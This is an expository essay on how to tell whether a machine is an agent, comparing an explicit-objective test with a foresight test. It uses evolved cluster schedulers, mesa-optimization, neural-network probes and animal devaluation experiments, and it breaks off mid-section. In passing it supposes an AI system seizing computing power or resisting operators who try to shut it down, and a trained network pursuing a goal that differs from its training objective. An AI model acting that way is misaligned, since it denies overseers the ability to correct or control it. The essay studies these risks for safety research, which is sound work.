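# Explicit objectives and foresight as tests of machine agency

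## Two tests that give different verdicts on the same machine

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. AI safety researchers need a sharper definition, because they use "agent" to distinguish machines that might one day work against the people who run them from machines that are only tools. Some of these researchers look for a goal written down inside the machine. Others look for whether the machine predicts the results of its actions and chooses accordingly. The two tests give the same result on many familiar machines, but different results on a kind of program that engineers now use routinely.

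### A loop that evolves schedulers

A computer cluster is a large group of machines that share a queue of jobs, and a scheduler is the program that decides which machine takes which job. Suppose an engineer wants a better scheduler and sets up a search loop, a program that repeatedly generates candidate schedulers, scores them and builds new ones from the best. In each round, one part of the loop, the proposer (today usually a language model), writes an altered version of a scheduler that has scored well. Another part, the scorer, runs the altered version on a small test cluster for an hour and counts the jobs finished. If the old scheduler finished 1,000 jobs and the new one finishes 1,012, the loop adds the new one to the store of good schedulers from which later rounds draw. If the new one finishes 990, the loop drops it. After a few thousand rounds, the engineer installs the best scheduler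 in the store.

Anyone who opens the code can find the goal. It is the line in the scorer that counts jobs finished per hour, and every choice the loop makes between candidates goes through that line. What the code lacks is any step that works out beforehand what an alteration will lead to. The loop makes the change, runs the program and reads off a number. It holds no picture of the cluster, or of what will happen once the new scheduler goes into service. (The language model that writes the alterations may well hold some such picture. The basic loop uses it only as a source of altered programs.)

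The example is barely invented. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of this kind at Google DeepMind, which they used on the scheduling of jobs across Google's data centres. The problem there was stranded capacity: a machine runs out of memory, say, while its processors still have room, and the spare processor time goes to waste. The loop evolved a short formula that ranks the available machines for each incoming job. Write $c$ for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and $m$ for the share of its free memory. The formula is

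$$\text{priority} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest priority, subject to some other objectives of the scheduling system. The two fractions together are smallest when $c = m$, so the formula favours a machine on which the job would use up processor and memory in equal proportion. Take a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free gets $-(0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1) = -2.5$. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free gets $-(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = -4.875$, and loses.

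The formula gives each machine a number for one job, while the scorer gives each formula a number for a whole workload. In the rest of this discussion, "the scheduler loop" means the loop that evolves the schedulers, and its "objective" means the number its scorer returns.

Google's engineers scored candidates in a simulator of their data centres, fed with historical snapshots of workloads, and then checked the winning formula on recent workloads not used in the search. A simulator forecasts how a real cluster would behave, which complicates the case, so the running example instead uses a plain test cluster, where the scorer only counts what happened. After the roll-out, Novikov and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.7% of Google's computing resources across all its data centres. The formula had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, when Google DeepMind published its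 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*.

Loops like this are now ordinary engineering, and building them doesn't require a theory of agency. Google Cloud presents the same cycle of mutation and scoring to its business customers. In *AgentServeSim* (2026), a language model rewrote the code that schedules the work of other language models. After 50 rounds, the completion time in a simulator fell by a little under 3%, from 2,619.4 to 2,545.8 seconds.

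### The vocabulary

An objective function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers being better. One example is jobs per hour. Novikov and colleagues give an example from mathematics, a search for large graphs (networks of points and lines) with some special property, in which the scoring code checks that a candidate graph has the property and returns its size. An objective function need not be part of the machine it describes, since an observer can always make one up to fit what the machine does. An explicit objective is one that exists as an identifiable part of the system and that the system uses to choose between options.

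A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function $\pi(s, a)$, the probability that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives.) "Below 19 degrees, switch the heating on" is a complete policy for a thermostat. The finished scheduler is also a policy, since it observes a job and some free machines and sends the job to one of them. A policy can work very well without containing an objective or predicting anything.

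A world model is an internal model that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. A commuter has a small one if she knows that the 8:10 train gets in at 9:00 and the 8:25 at 9:20. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the textbook wording, which defines planning as any way of deciding on a course of action by considering possible future situations before experiencing them. The commuter plans when she takes the 8:10 because the 8:25 would make her late. She also uses foresight, which from here on means choosing an action because a world model predicts that it leads to a preferred outcome.

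Systems can learn from reward with or without such a model, and course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze. A model-free rat stores a value for every turn at every junction, built up over many runs, and takes the turn with the largest value. A model-based rat has learned which turn leads to which place, and it uses that knowledge to compute the value of each turn when it reaches a junction. In a familiar maze, an observer could hardly tell the two apart. But if someone empties the food box at the end of the left arm and lets each rat see it once, the model-based rat can change its choice at the first junction straight away, while the model-free rat has to run the route again, perhaps several times, before its stored values fall.

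Arguments about risk depend mostly on the last term, power-seeking. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes power as something that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing capacity or influence. Power-seeking is active effort to gain or keep it. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to calculate better routes to town A, or resisted when the operators tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks the difference matters a great deal, since a system that only misdirects electricity does nothing to stop people from noticing and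 repairing the fault.

### The two tests

Under the explicit-objective test, a machine counts as an agent, or as an optimizer of the worrying kind, if it contains an objective as an identifiable part and uses that part to choose between options. The best-known version is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally using an explicitly represented objective.

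Under the foresight test, a machine counts as an agent if it chooses its actions because a world model predicts they will lead to preferred outcomes. Carlsmith's "agentic planning" is a version of this test. He adds, partly in reply to Hubinger and colleagues, that a planner need not contain an explicitly represented objective function.

Since a machine can pass or fail each test separately, there are four combinations.

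| | Foresight | No foresight |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit objective** | A chess program that searches a tree of moves | The basic scheduler loop |
| **No explicit objective** | A neural network that plans without a written objective (disputed) | A bottle cap |

The chess program is the easy case because a programmer could point to both its world model and its objective. Its world model is the rules of chess, which determine the position each move produces. Its objective is the function that scores positions. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well.

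The bottle cap is almost as easy to classify. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan uses this example, which he credits to Abram Demski, against the idea that a system optimises whatever would turn out much worse without it. Without the cap the water would evaporate or spill, so by that standard the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle. Filan finds this clearly wrong because the cap is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues exclude the cap for the same reason, and Carlsmith excludes it because it does nothing close to planning.

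That leaves the two cells where the tests disagree. The scheduler loop belongs in one of them because it has an explicit objective but doesn't look ahead. The other cell, for systems that look ahead without an explicit objective, is hard to fill with a case that everyone accepts. A neural network consists of numerical weights adjusted by training, and nobody writes an objective into those weights by hand. Some networks nevertheless behave as though they planned. Carlsmith mentions AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft and carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play. He leaves open whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions. If someone showed that such a network plans, a defender of the explicit-objective test could reply that the objective must be somewhere in the weights, in a form that nobody has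 learned to read. So the dispute is partly about whether these networks look ahead and partly about what it takes for an objective to be "in" a system. Humans raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith uses human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, as his model of foresight. Hubinger and colleagues write of an objective function stored in the human brain, but nobody has located it there.

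### Why the verdict matters

People use the word "agent" loosely, and Novikov and colleagues call their system a "coding agent" without meaning anything ominous by it. But Filan gives a practical reason to care about the definition. He worries that people will write code containing optimisers without realising it. For instance, a controller they train for a machine might turn out to choose actions by a measure of its own, which matched the intended reward only during training. He wants a definition that people can check against the source code, partly so that they can avoid running such systems in the first place. Carlsmith has a related purpose in defining planning, which is to pick out the kind of thinking to which arguments about the usefulness of power would apply. He names confusion about these concepts as one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

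Abel and colleagues would add that any test of a machine's agency depends on prior choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. In the scheduler's case, the choice of boundary alone can change a verdict. The count of jobs per hour is inside the system if the boundary encloses the whole loop, but comes from outside if it encloses only the proposer. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, on philosophical grounds and without a formal proof. That seems too strong for this case, because an engineer who wants to know what may happen while the loop runs overnight has a good reason to draw the boundary around everything that will be running. Abel and colleagues leave room for this, since they consider, among other ways of making such choices, judging each by how well it predicts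 or explains what a system does.

People worried about AI want to predict which machines would try to gain or keep power, and a test can match ordinary usage of "agent" very well and still predict this poorly. The chess program passes both tests, yet nobody worries about it. Its world model covers only the board, so it can't represent what more computing capacity would do for it or what would happen if someone switched it off. Carlsmith makes the same point about the Go program AlphaGo, which plans but lacks what he calls strategic awareness, a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would bring about.

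The two tests would also lead a safety inspector to focus on different systems. An inspector who searches source code for a written objective will flag every search loop in the industry, including Google's scheduling loop, but may find nothing to flag in a network that plans. One who looks for foresight will pass the scheduling loop and spend the time on networks, where it is much harder to tell whether they plan. Either inspector could waste effort on harmless machines, but clearing a dangerous one would be worse. Which inspector is more likely to do that depends on whether power-seeking requires a written objective, requires foresight, or can arise from selection on a score alone.

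## What it means for a system to contain its objective

Hubinger and colleagues wrote for people who train neural networks and can't tell afterwards what kind of program they have produced. Their full definition of an optimizer is a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This covers the scheduler loop, the chess program and also the process that trains a neural network, because that process searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the network's errors.

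"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that one optimizer may produce another. It calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective (it takes "mesa" as the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training and is whatever criterion happened to give good results there, so the two can differ without anyone noticing.

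### Why the definition looks inside

In a 2021 interview about the paper on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Hubinger explained why he didn't want to define optimizers by their behaviour. Suppose engineers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. A network that heads for exits and a network that heads for green arrows will behave identically throughout training, but will go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. The engineers can't tell from training behaviour which network they have, so they have to look at how it works. Hubinger's example of a real system was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it consisted mostly of rules of thumb, which training had kept because they won games, with little internal search and no coherent objective, even though it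 looked as if it was trying to win.

Judging by behaviour alone also attributes objectives to too many things. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what a system does, and they point out that arguably everything has one. The observer can always write a function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. A bottle cap perfectly optimizes the function written for it in this way. But that function is useless for prediction, because finding out which behaviour scores 1 in a new situation requires first finding out what the cap does there. Requiring the objective to be in the system rules out such functions, since no part of the cap contains or uses the function.

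Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) excludes bottle caps without looking for an objective. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a small set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Water in a capped bottle merely stays where it is, and a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does qualify, as does a growing tree. Flint accepts this because he wants a concept broader than agency. Anyone trying to pick out dangerous machines would still need to narrow the concept a lot.

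A structural definition has another use, which is to let people reason about when training will produce an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Let $P$ be the total amount of optimization that training can supply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in play. The environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can tune separate rules for each situation, which divides its effort $N$ ways. Or it can spend an amount $f(x)$ on building a general search into the network, which then does $x$ bits of work in whatever situation it meets. Each situation gets

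$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Take $P = 1000$ and, purely for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$. With two situations, the best choice is $x = 1$, and it hardly matters: 500.5 bits against 500 with no search. With 40 situations, the best choice is $x = 20$, which gives $15 + 20 = 35$ bits against 25. So varied tasks favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most questionable is probably that the situations have nothing in common, because real ones overlap a great deal and a rule tuned for one will often serve in others.

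### Three readings of "explicitly represented"

The phrase "explicitly represented" can mean at least three things. It may mean that some component of the system computes the score. It may mean that this component also causes the choice between options. Or it may mean that replacing the component makes the system pursue something else about as competently as before.

An engineer can check all three in the scheduler loop by editing the code. The line that counts finished jobs is the component that computes the score. To check that this line causes the choice, the engineer can change its result. If it returns 1,090 for a candidate that finished only 990 jobs, the loop keeps that candidate instead of dropping it, and builds new schedulers from it. If the line only wrote its count to a log file, changing the count would not affect which candidates the loop keeps.

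To check for redirection, the engineer replaces the scoring line with one that returns the negative of the average time a job waits in the queue, so that shorter waits score higher. The code that alters schedulers and the code that stores them stay the same. After a few thousand more rounds, the store should hold schedulers that keep waits short, though some may be worse than the earlier ones at finishing jobs. The loop has to rescore the old schedulers in the store because their scores are in jobs per hour. If the engineer's instructions to the language model ask for a scheduler that finishes more jobs, then part of the objective is in those instructions as well as in the scorer, and the model will keep writing that kind of scheduler until someone changes them.

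These readings can give different answers even for very short programs. Flint prints one that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step downhill. The program holds a current estimate $x$. One line, named "objective", computes $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is smallest when $x$ is the square root of two. The next line computes the slope of that function, $4x(x^2 - 2)$, and the program then moves $x$ against the slope by a thousandth of the slope's size. Starting from 1, the slope is $-4$ and the new estimate is 1.004. Because the step uses only the slope, the program would still arrive at the square root of two if someone deleted the objective line or changed the 2 it subtracts to a 3. To make the program find the square root of three, they would have to edit the slope. So the program contains a correctly labelled component that computes the score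 but has no effect on the estimate.

Other programs have no such line. A program can find $1/\sqrt{a}$ by repeating one instruction: replace $y$ with $y(1.5 - ay^2/2)$. For $a = 4$, an estimate of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then about 0.498, and approaches 0.5. The programmer derived this instruction beforehand from the aim of making $1/y^2$ equal to $a$. The program contains only the instruction and never computes how far $1/y^2$ is from $a$.

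Filan gave Hubinger another puzzle on AXRP. A bad programmer writes a maze program with a function called "my_utility", which returns the length of a path, and another called "my_maximizer", which mistakenly picks the option with the lowest value. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of "my_utility". That function computes a number and causes the choice, and replacing it would redirect the program. But its effect depends on the surrounding code, so someone who reads only the function, or only its name, will get the objective backwards.

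Of the three readings, the causal one fits the paper best, because Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as the objective that the optimizer is actively using. Redirection is then a good test of it. Flint's word is retargetability, and his version asks whether a microscopic change can leave a system optimizing but give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot passes, since changing a few memory registers sends the vase elsewhere. A ball in a valley fails. A tree is in between, because anyone who wanted leaves of a different shape would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once. (Some theorems about power-seeking also rest on retargetability, though they apply it to whatever process picks the policy.)

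A thermostat passes the test, because turning the dial changes its target temperature, but it compares no options and so fails the part of the definition that requires search. Every neural network also passes if the experimenter may change as much as she likes, because she can retrain it from scratch to do something else. The test is therefore meaningful only if the change is small and leaves the system's skills intact. Nobody has given an exact limit for "small", which is a much bigger problem for a network with billions of weights than for a scoring line of a dozen characters.

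### Looking for an objective in a trained network

A trained network has no line of code that computes a score. The training code has one, but editing it after training doesn't change the network, just as editing the loop's scorer doesn't change a scheduler already in service. If the network has its own objective, it is in the weights or in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

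Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off those internal numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model navigating a two-dimensional grid towards a goal square. The probes recovered a coarse map, including roughly where the agent and the goal were, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. These probes were non-linear, which means the model encoded the information in a form that a simple weighted sum could not pick up.

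That is evidence that the network represents something about its goal, but it doesn't establish an explicit objective on any of the three readings. The map gives the goal's location, which is not a score for options, and its agreement with the agent's actions could arise either because the map caused them or because both depended on something else. A natural next experiment would be to alter the internal map so that the goal appears in another square, and see whether the agent goes there. Even if it did, this wouldn't show that its objective had changed, since an agent that wants to reach the exit will also walk to the wrong square if someone misleads it about where the exit is. To show that they had replaced the objective, the experimenters would have to get the agent to seek a different kind of thing while leaving its beliefs about the grid alone.

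A second line of work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers worked out by hand a set of weights that makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its activations while it processes an input, and then reported that training finds the same weights. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* rejects the evidence for this claim. Even if the claim is true, the weights carry out the downhill step for only one measure of error, the squared error, much as the slope line does in Flint's program. They contain no general procedure that takes a measure of error and descends it, so there is no part to swap for another measure. Such a network would behave exactly like an optimizer of squared error but would still fail the retargeting test.

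Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the whole search is misconceived because goal-directedness is not an objective property that an instrument could detect. In their view, a probe's result depends on how the researcher interprets internal states. One of their reasons is that different systems, or different parts of one system, can realise the same goal in different ways, so a probe trained on some examples may not detect others. Another is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse aware only of looking for something yellow may in fact be looking for cheese, because the yellow thing in its surroundings is cheese. They also ask how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

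Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and used a second classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Given enough examples, the classifier did no better than chance, and a non-linear classifier did no better than a linear one. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the failure. The result bears less on Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition than it seems to, because a small network that sorts points doesn't search through options and so, on that definition, has no objective of its own for a probe to find. The "goal" in this experiment was the task that the experimenters had trained the network for. The probe also used only weights, whereas the grid-world probes read activations while the agent was working.

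The philosophical argument holds up better than the experiment. It applies fully to neural networks, where a researcher must decide what would count as a goal before training a probe to find one. It is much weaker against the scheduler loop, because the code fixes how finely to describe the objective, as jobs finished on this test cluster in one hour. One can still ask whether the loop's real objective is good service for the cluster's users, but anyone can see which number determines what the loop keeps.

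### Selection and control

Demski raised a different objection in *Selection vs Control*, soon after the paper appeared. He argues that people use "optimization" for two different kinds of thing, and that Hubinger and colleagues cover only one.

A selection process can try any option in its search space and get feedback on how good it is. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. Demski's example of a powerful selection process is natural selection. A control process gets only one path through the world. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which must keep deciding how to steer based on signals from its sensors. Every decision affects the result and changes what is possible afterwards. To judge how well the missile optimises, an observer has to imagine the courses it didn't take, and may also have to guess its objective, because a controller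 doesn't have to contain one.

The scheduler example includes both selection and control. The loop is a selection process, since a bad candidate only uses up an hour on a test cluster. The scheduler it produces is a control process, because each real job it sends to a machine leaves less room there afterwards. If the engineer tested candidates on the live cluster instead, the loop would start to look like control, because every bad trial would delay somebody's work. Demski discusses this kind of problem using the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and every pull is both an experiment and a bet. He counts it as control. He also tries several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, such as the quality of the feedback or whether individual outcomes matter along the way, but he finds counterexamples to each and admits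 that he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

His examples nevertheless challenge the 2019 definition. A plant works like a very complicated thermostat, achieving difficult things in difficult surroundings with no apparent target written in it. A guided missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but it probably steers by fixed formulas and doesn't search. Demski isn't sure how real missiles work. If they work like that, they aren't optimizers under the definition, although they reason about how to reach an objective that their world model represents. A chess program qualifies because it is a controller with a selection process inside, and Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage. He also thinks a trained network could optimize powerfully for the wrong thing with no internal search. The harm might be severe, though he wouldn't expect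 such a network to plan a betrayal step by step.

Hubinger answered on AXRP that the definition was never meant to cover every model worth worrying about, only a large class that there is some reason to expect. The paper makes a similar concession in a footnote. Its ultimate concern is optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. This is a fair answer from researchers choosing what to study first, but it is not much help to a safety inspector, who can't clear a system just because it falls outside an admittedly incomplete definition.

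### People, and optimizers without a fixed objective

Hubinger and colleagues use humans to illustrate the definition, but humans fit it awkwardly. In their analogy, evolution is a base optimizer that selects for passing on genes. It produced human brains, which search for ways to get other things, so people can decide not to have children. Filan pressed Hubinger on whether a person really searches for options that score high on an objective stored in the brain, using himself as an example. He jumps at loud noises, he was asking questions at that moment because the interview was in his calendar, and when he is hungry he cooks something without comparing all possible futures. Hubinger replied that constant search would take far too much computation for any brain, and that it is enough if people sometimes search, for instance when they revise the habits they otherwise follow. He still called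 humans a "relatively non-central" example.

That reply supports the word "search" better than the word "explicitly". People do sometimes compare plans, but they may do so without anything like a stable function that assigns numbers. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes dropping utility functions as the way to think about the goals of intelligent agents. He suggests that a goal is more like a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know what a world model is. He also suggests that the outermost loop of human decision-making may be a control process after all. If he is right, a person could have a goal that causes her choices, and that someone could in principle replace, without any part of her brain computing a score.

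Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", said in a later discussion that he sympathised with the complaint that talk of mesa-optimization is too specific. He wants to keep the claim that a system's goal can differ from the criterion by which training selected it, which requires no theory of how the goal is stored. The green arrow example supports this. A network with the fixed rule "move towards green" does no search and holds no objective, yet it will walk to the middle of the large maze just as a network whose objective is to reach the arrow would. The simplest version of the failure that Hubinger and colleagues describe can therefore occur in a system that their definition excludes. A wall across the direct route would distinguish the two networks, because only one that searches could be expected to find a way round it.

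General-purpose optimizers raise the opposite difficulty, because they search without having any particular objective. Gradient descent needs both something to improve and a function to improve it by, and without the function it optimizes nothing. Similarly, a large language model looks for ways to do whatever its prompt asks, and usually doesn't search if the prompt asks for nothing. One can conclude that neither has an objective of its own, or one can say, as most people implicitly do when they talk about training, that the optimizer is gradient descent together with the particular error function it is given. The second view makes better sense of the 2019 paper, which refers throughout to *the* base objective and *the* mesa-objective. It also means that inspectors have to examine each search loop as it will actually run, because a software library for such loops contains no objective until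 a user supplies a scorer.

### What an inspector learns from the scoring line

An inspector who finds the scoring line in the scheduler loop, and checks that it causes the choice, learns what the loop selects for. No one can currently say as much about most neural networks. She can predict that later schedulers will tend to finish more jobs per hour on the test cluster, and she can redirect the process by editing the line.

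She learns much less about how they will do it. A scheduler that puts off every long job and rushes through the short ones may finish more jobs in an hour than one that treats all jobs fairly, and so score higher. The line also doesn't show how far ahead anything in the loop looks. It covers one hour, so a scheduler that slowly fills the cluster's memory and crashes the cluster on the third day can score as well as one that runs for years.

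The objective in Google's priority formula covers an even shorter span, since it concerns where to put one job at one moment. The formula computes the scores that determine which machine gets the job, and a different formula would send jobs to different machines. It therefore satisfies all three readings, and Google has been running a mesa-optimizer in production unless "search" requires more than ranking a list.

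The same line that counts jobs per hour could also be the objective of a program that models the cluster, the people who run it and their budget for next year, and works out which of its actions would lead to more finished jobs. To tell that program from the scheduler loop, the inspector would have to look at how each one generates its options and whether it predicts their results before acting.

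## What it means to act with foresight

A system that acts with foresight follows one rule, at least roughly. In a situation $s$, it chooses the action $a$ that gives the highest value of

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\; V(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability, according to the system's world model, that outcome $o$ will follow from the action, and $V(o)$ is the value the system places on that outcome. The rule combines a prediction, a valuation, and a choice that the system makes because of both.

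In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) define agency for an argument about physics. They illustrate their decision rule with someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet counts as −10 and the exercise as +5, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5. Walking is then worth $(0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3$, and if the bus is worth 0, she takes the bus. If the chance of rain were only 0.3, walking would be worth +2 and she would walk. She would also walk if she stopped minding the rain. But if she did the calculation and then took the bus out of habit, her prediction and valuation would not explain her choice. Adlam and colleagues accept that people rarely calculate like this, and offer the formula as an idealization of what deliberation roughly achieves.

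*Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) summarises what philosophers call the standard story of action, in which a movement is an action if it is caused by a desire for some state of the world and a belief that the movement will bring that state about. One objection is that a desire and belief can cause a movement the person didn't choose. For example, they might unnerve a man so much that his arm jerks in exactly the way he had meant to move it. For a movement to show foresight, then, the prediction and the valuation have to cause the movement through a comparison of options.

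Most actions also lead to further choices. Liljeholm gives the usual formula for this case, in which the value of an action includes the value of the best action available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\,r(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

The next situation is $s'$, the reward there is $r(s')$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a corridor gives no reward but always leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering the corridor is worth 9, which is more than an immediate reward of 2.

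Liljeholm doubts that expected values are a good measure of agency. One room might have a button that mostly delivers food and another that mostly delivers water, while both buttons in a second room deliver the same mixture. All four buttons have the same expected value to someone equally hungry and thirsty. But after a large meal she will want water, and only the first room lets her choose it. This is a problem for a rule based only on the next step, but a planner whose world model includes its own later thirst will already prefer the first room. People may not need to work that out each time. When Norton and Liljeholm let participants choose between gambling rooms, a model that treated this kind of control as a reward in itself predicted their choices better than one based only on money.

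### Consequentialists and pseudoconsequentialists

The version of the rule that AI safety researchers know best is in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an unsigned entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. Carlsmith believes the author is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. A consequentialist, in this sense, does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. (The word has nothing to do here with the moral theory of the same name.)

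The entry uses the definition to show what people assume when they predict a machine's behaviour. For example, they might predict that a machine that cares only about paperclips would try to make itself more intelligent. That follows only if the machine can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and if it doesn't, forecasts more paperclips if it does, ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and acts on the result.

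A chess program that searches ahead is a consequentialist only about the board. People can follow a chain of events across domains. For example, a good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. Arbital treats this wider kind of consequentialism as a critical aspect of human intelligence.

A pseudoconsequentialist behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for their results, but it has no model and makes no forecasts. Natural selection is the main example. We can fairly say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but nothing in evolution predicted that they would. Spiders that weave good webs exist because their ancestors wove good webs, ate and reproduced. A learning program that plays Pong, the early video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, may be similar.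 It might repeat movements that came before a previous win without predicting what will happen if it moves the paddle up.

A process that only repeats what worked before can look like foresight as long as its surroundings stay the same. Natural selection, for example, didn't respond when birth control let people have sex without having children. It can respond only over later generations, as some people have more children than others. To tell a system with foresight from one that only repeats past successes, an observer should change something that matters and watch what the system does before it has had time to learn from new results.

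### The devaluation test

Psychologists have tested animals for foresight for decades. In the simplest version, a rat has learned a maze with two arms. The left arm leads to food, which is worth 10 to the rat, and the right arm leads to water, worth 6. The experimenter takes the rat out of the maze and makes the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat that food until it wants no more. She then puts the rat back at the junction. It has not explored either arm since the food lost its value.

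| How the rat chooses | Before | After the food loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| By stored values | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 10, right 6: goes left |
| By a world model | Left gives food, 10; right gives water, 6: goes left | Left gives food, 0; right gives water, 6: goes right |

The first rat will eventually change its behaviour. Each time it goes left and finds food it doesn't want, the stored value moves part of the way towards the value of what it just received. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, the stored value falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90, so the first rat makes five wasted trips before it turns right, while the second rat makes none.

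*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and let the animals find out that they no longer liked it. When they returned to the lever, animals with only moderate training pressed less. The lever had to deliver nothing during this final stage. If pressing had produced the spoiled reward, an animal working purely from stored values would have learned to stop, and the experimenter couldn't have told it from one that looked ahead. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* gives the same reason for withholding feedback from human participants.

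In a test with one lever, an animal may press less because it feels ill and is doing less of everything, so later designs use two actions. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a design in which an animal presses a lever for one food and pulls a chain for another, and then eats one of the foods freely until it is full. General listlessness would reduce both actions. If the animal is full of the food that the lever delivers, it has a reason to stop pressing the lever and keep pulling the chain only if it connects the lever with that food. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* uses a human version in which people tilt a vending machine left or right. The experimenters tell them that one of the two outcomes is now worth fewer credits, and count how often they tilt it each way.

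The same animal can pass or fail a test of foresight depending on how much practice it has had. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that moderately trained rats adapt easily, while heavily trained rats and humans carry on as before, which psychologists call habit. The evidence for this in humans is weaker. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to produce habits in people through repetition.

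Failing the test is also weaker evidence than passing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters who don't devalue the outcome enough will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In the maze above, if the food's value fell only from 10 to 7, a rat with a perfect world model would still go left. Testing a machine would raise the same problem, and the error would be the more dangerous kind, because testers would mistake a system that plans for one that doesn't.

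A subject can also pass the test without foresight if the change isn't new to it. A rat that has often run the maze both hungry and full may have stored a set of values for each condition, and could switch arms without predicting anything. The test therefore requires a change for which the subject has no stored values. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that stored values can't adjust to such a change without further training.

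### What a system needs in order to pass

When the food loses its value, the number 10 stored against "left" stays the same, because nothing links it to the food. To pass, the rat must have stored that left leads to food, and it must look up what food is worth when it chooses. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes this as goal-directed control, in which a system represents the value of outcomes separately from the links between actions and outcomes, and combines the two to evaluate each action.

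Psychologists test the second half as well. By the definition in *Hierarchical Action Control*, an action is goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in the value of its consequences and to changes in whether it causes them. Early theories measured the causal link as

$$\Delta P = p(r \mid a) - p(r \mid \text{not } a)$$

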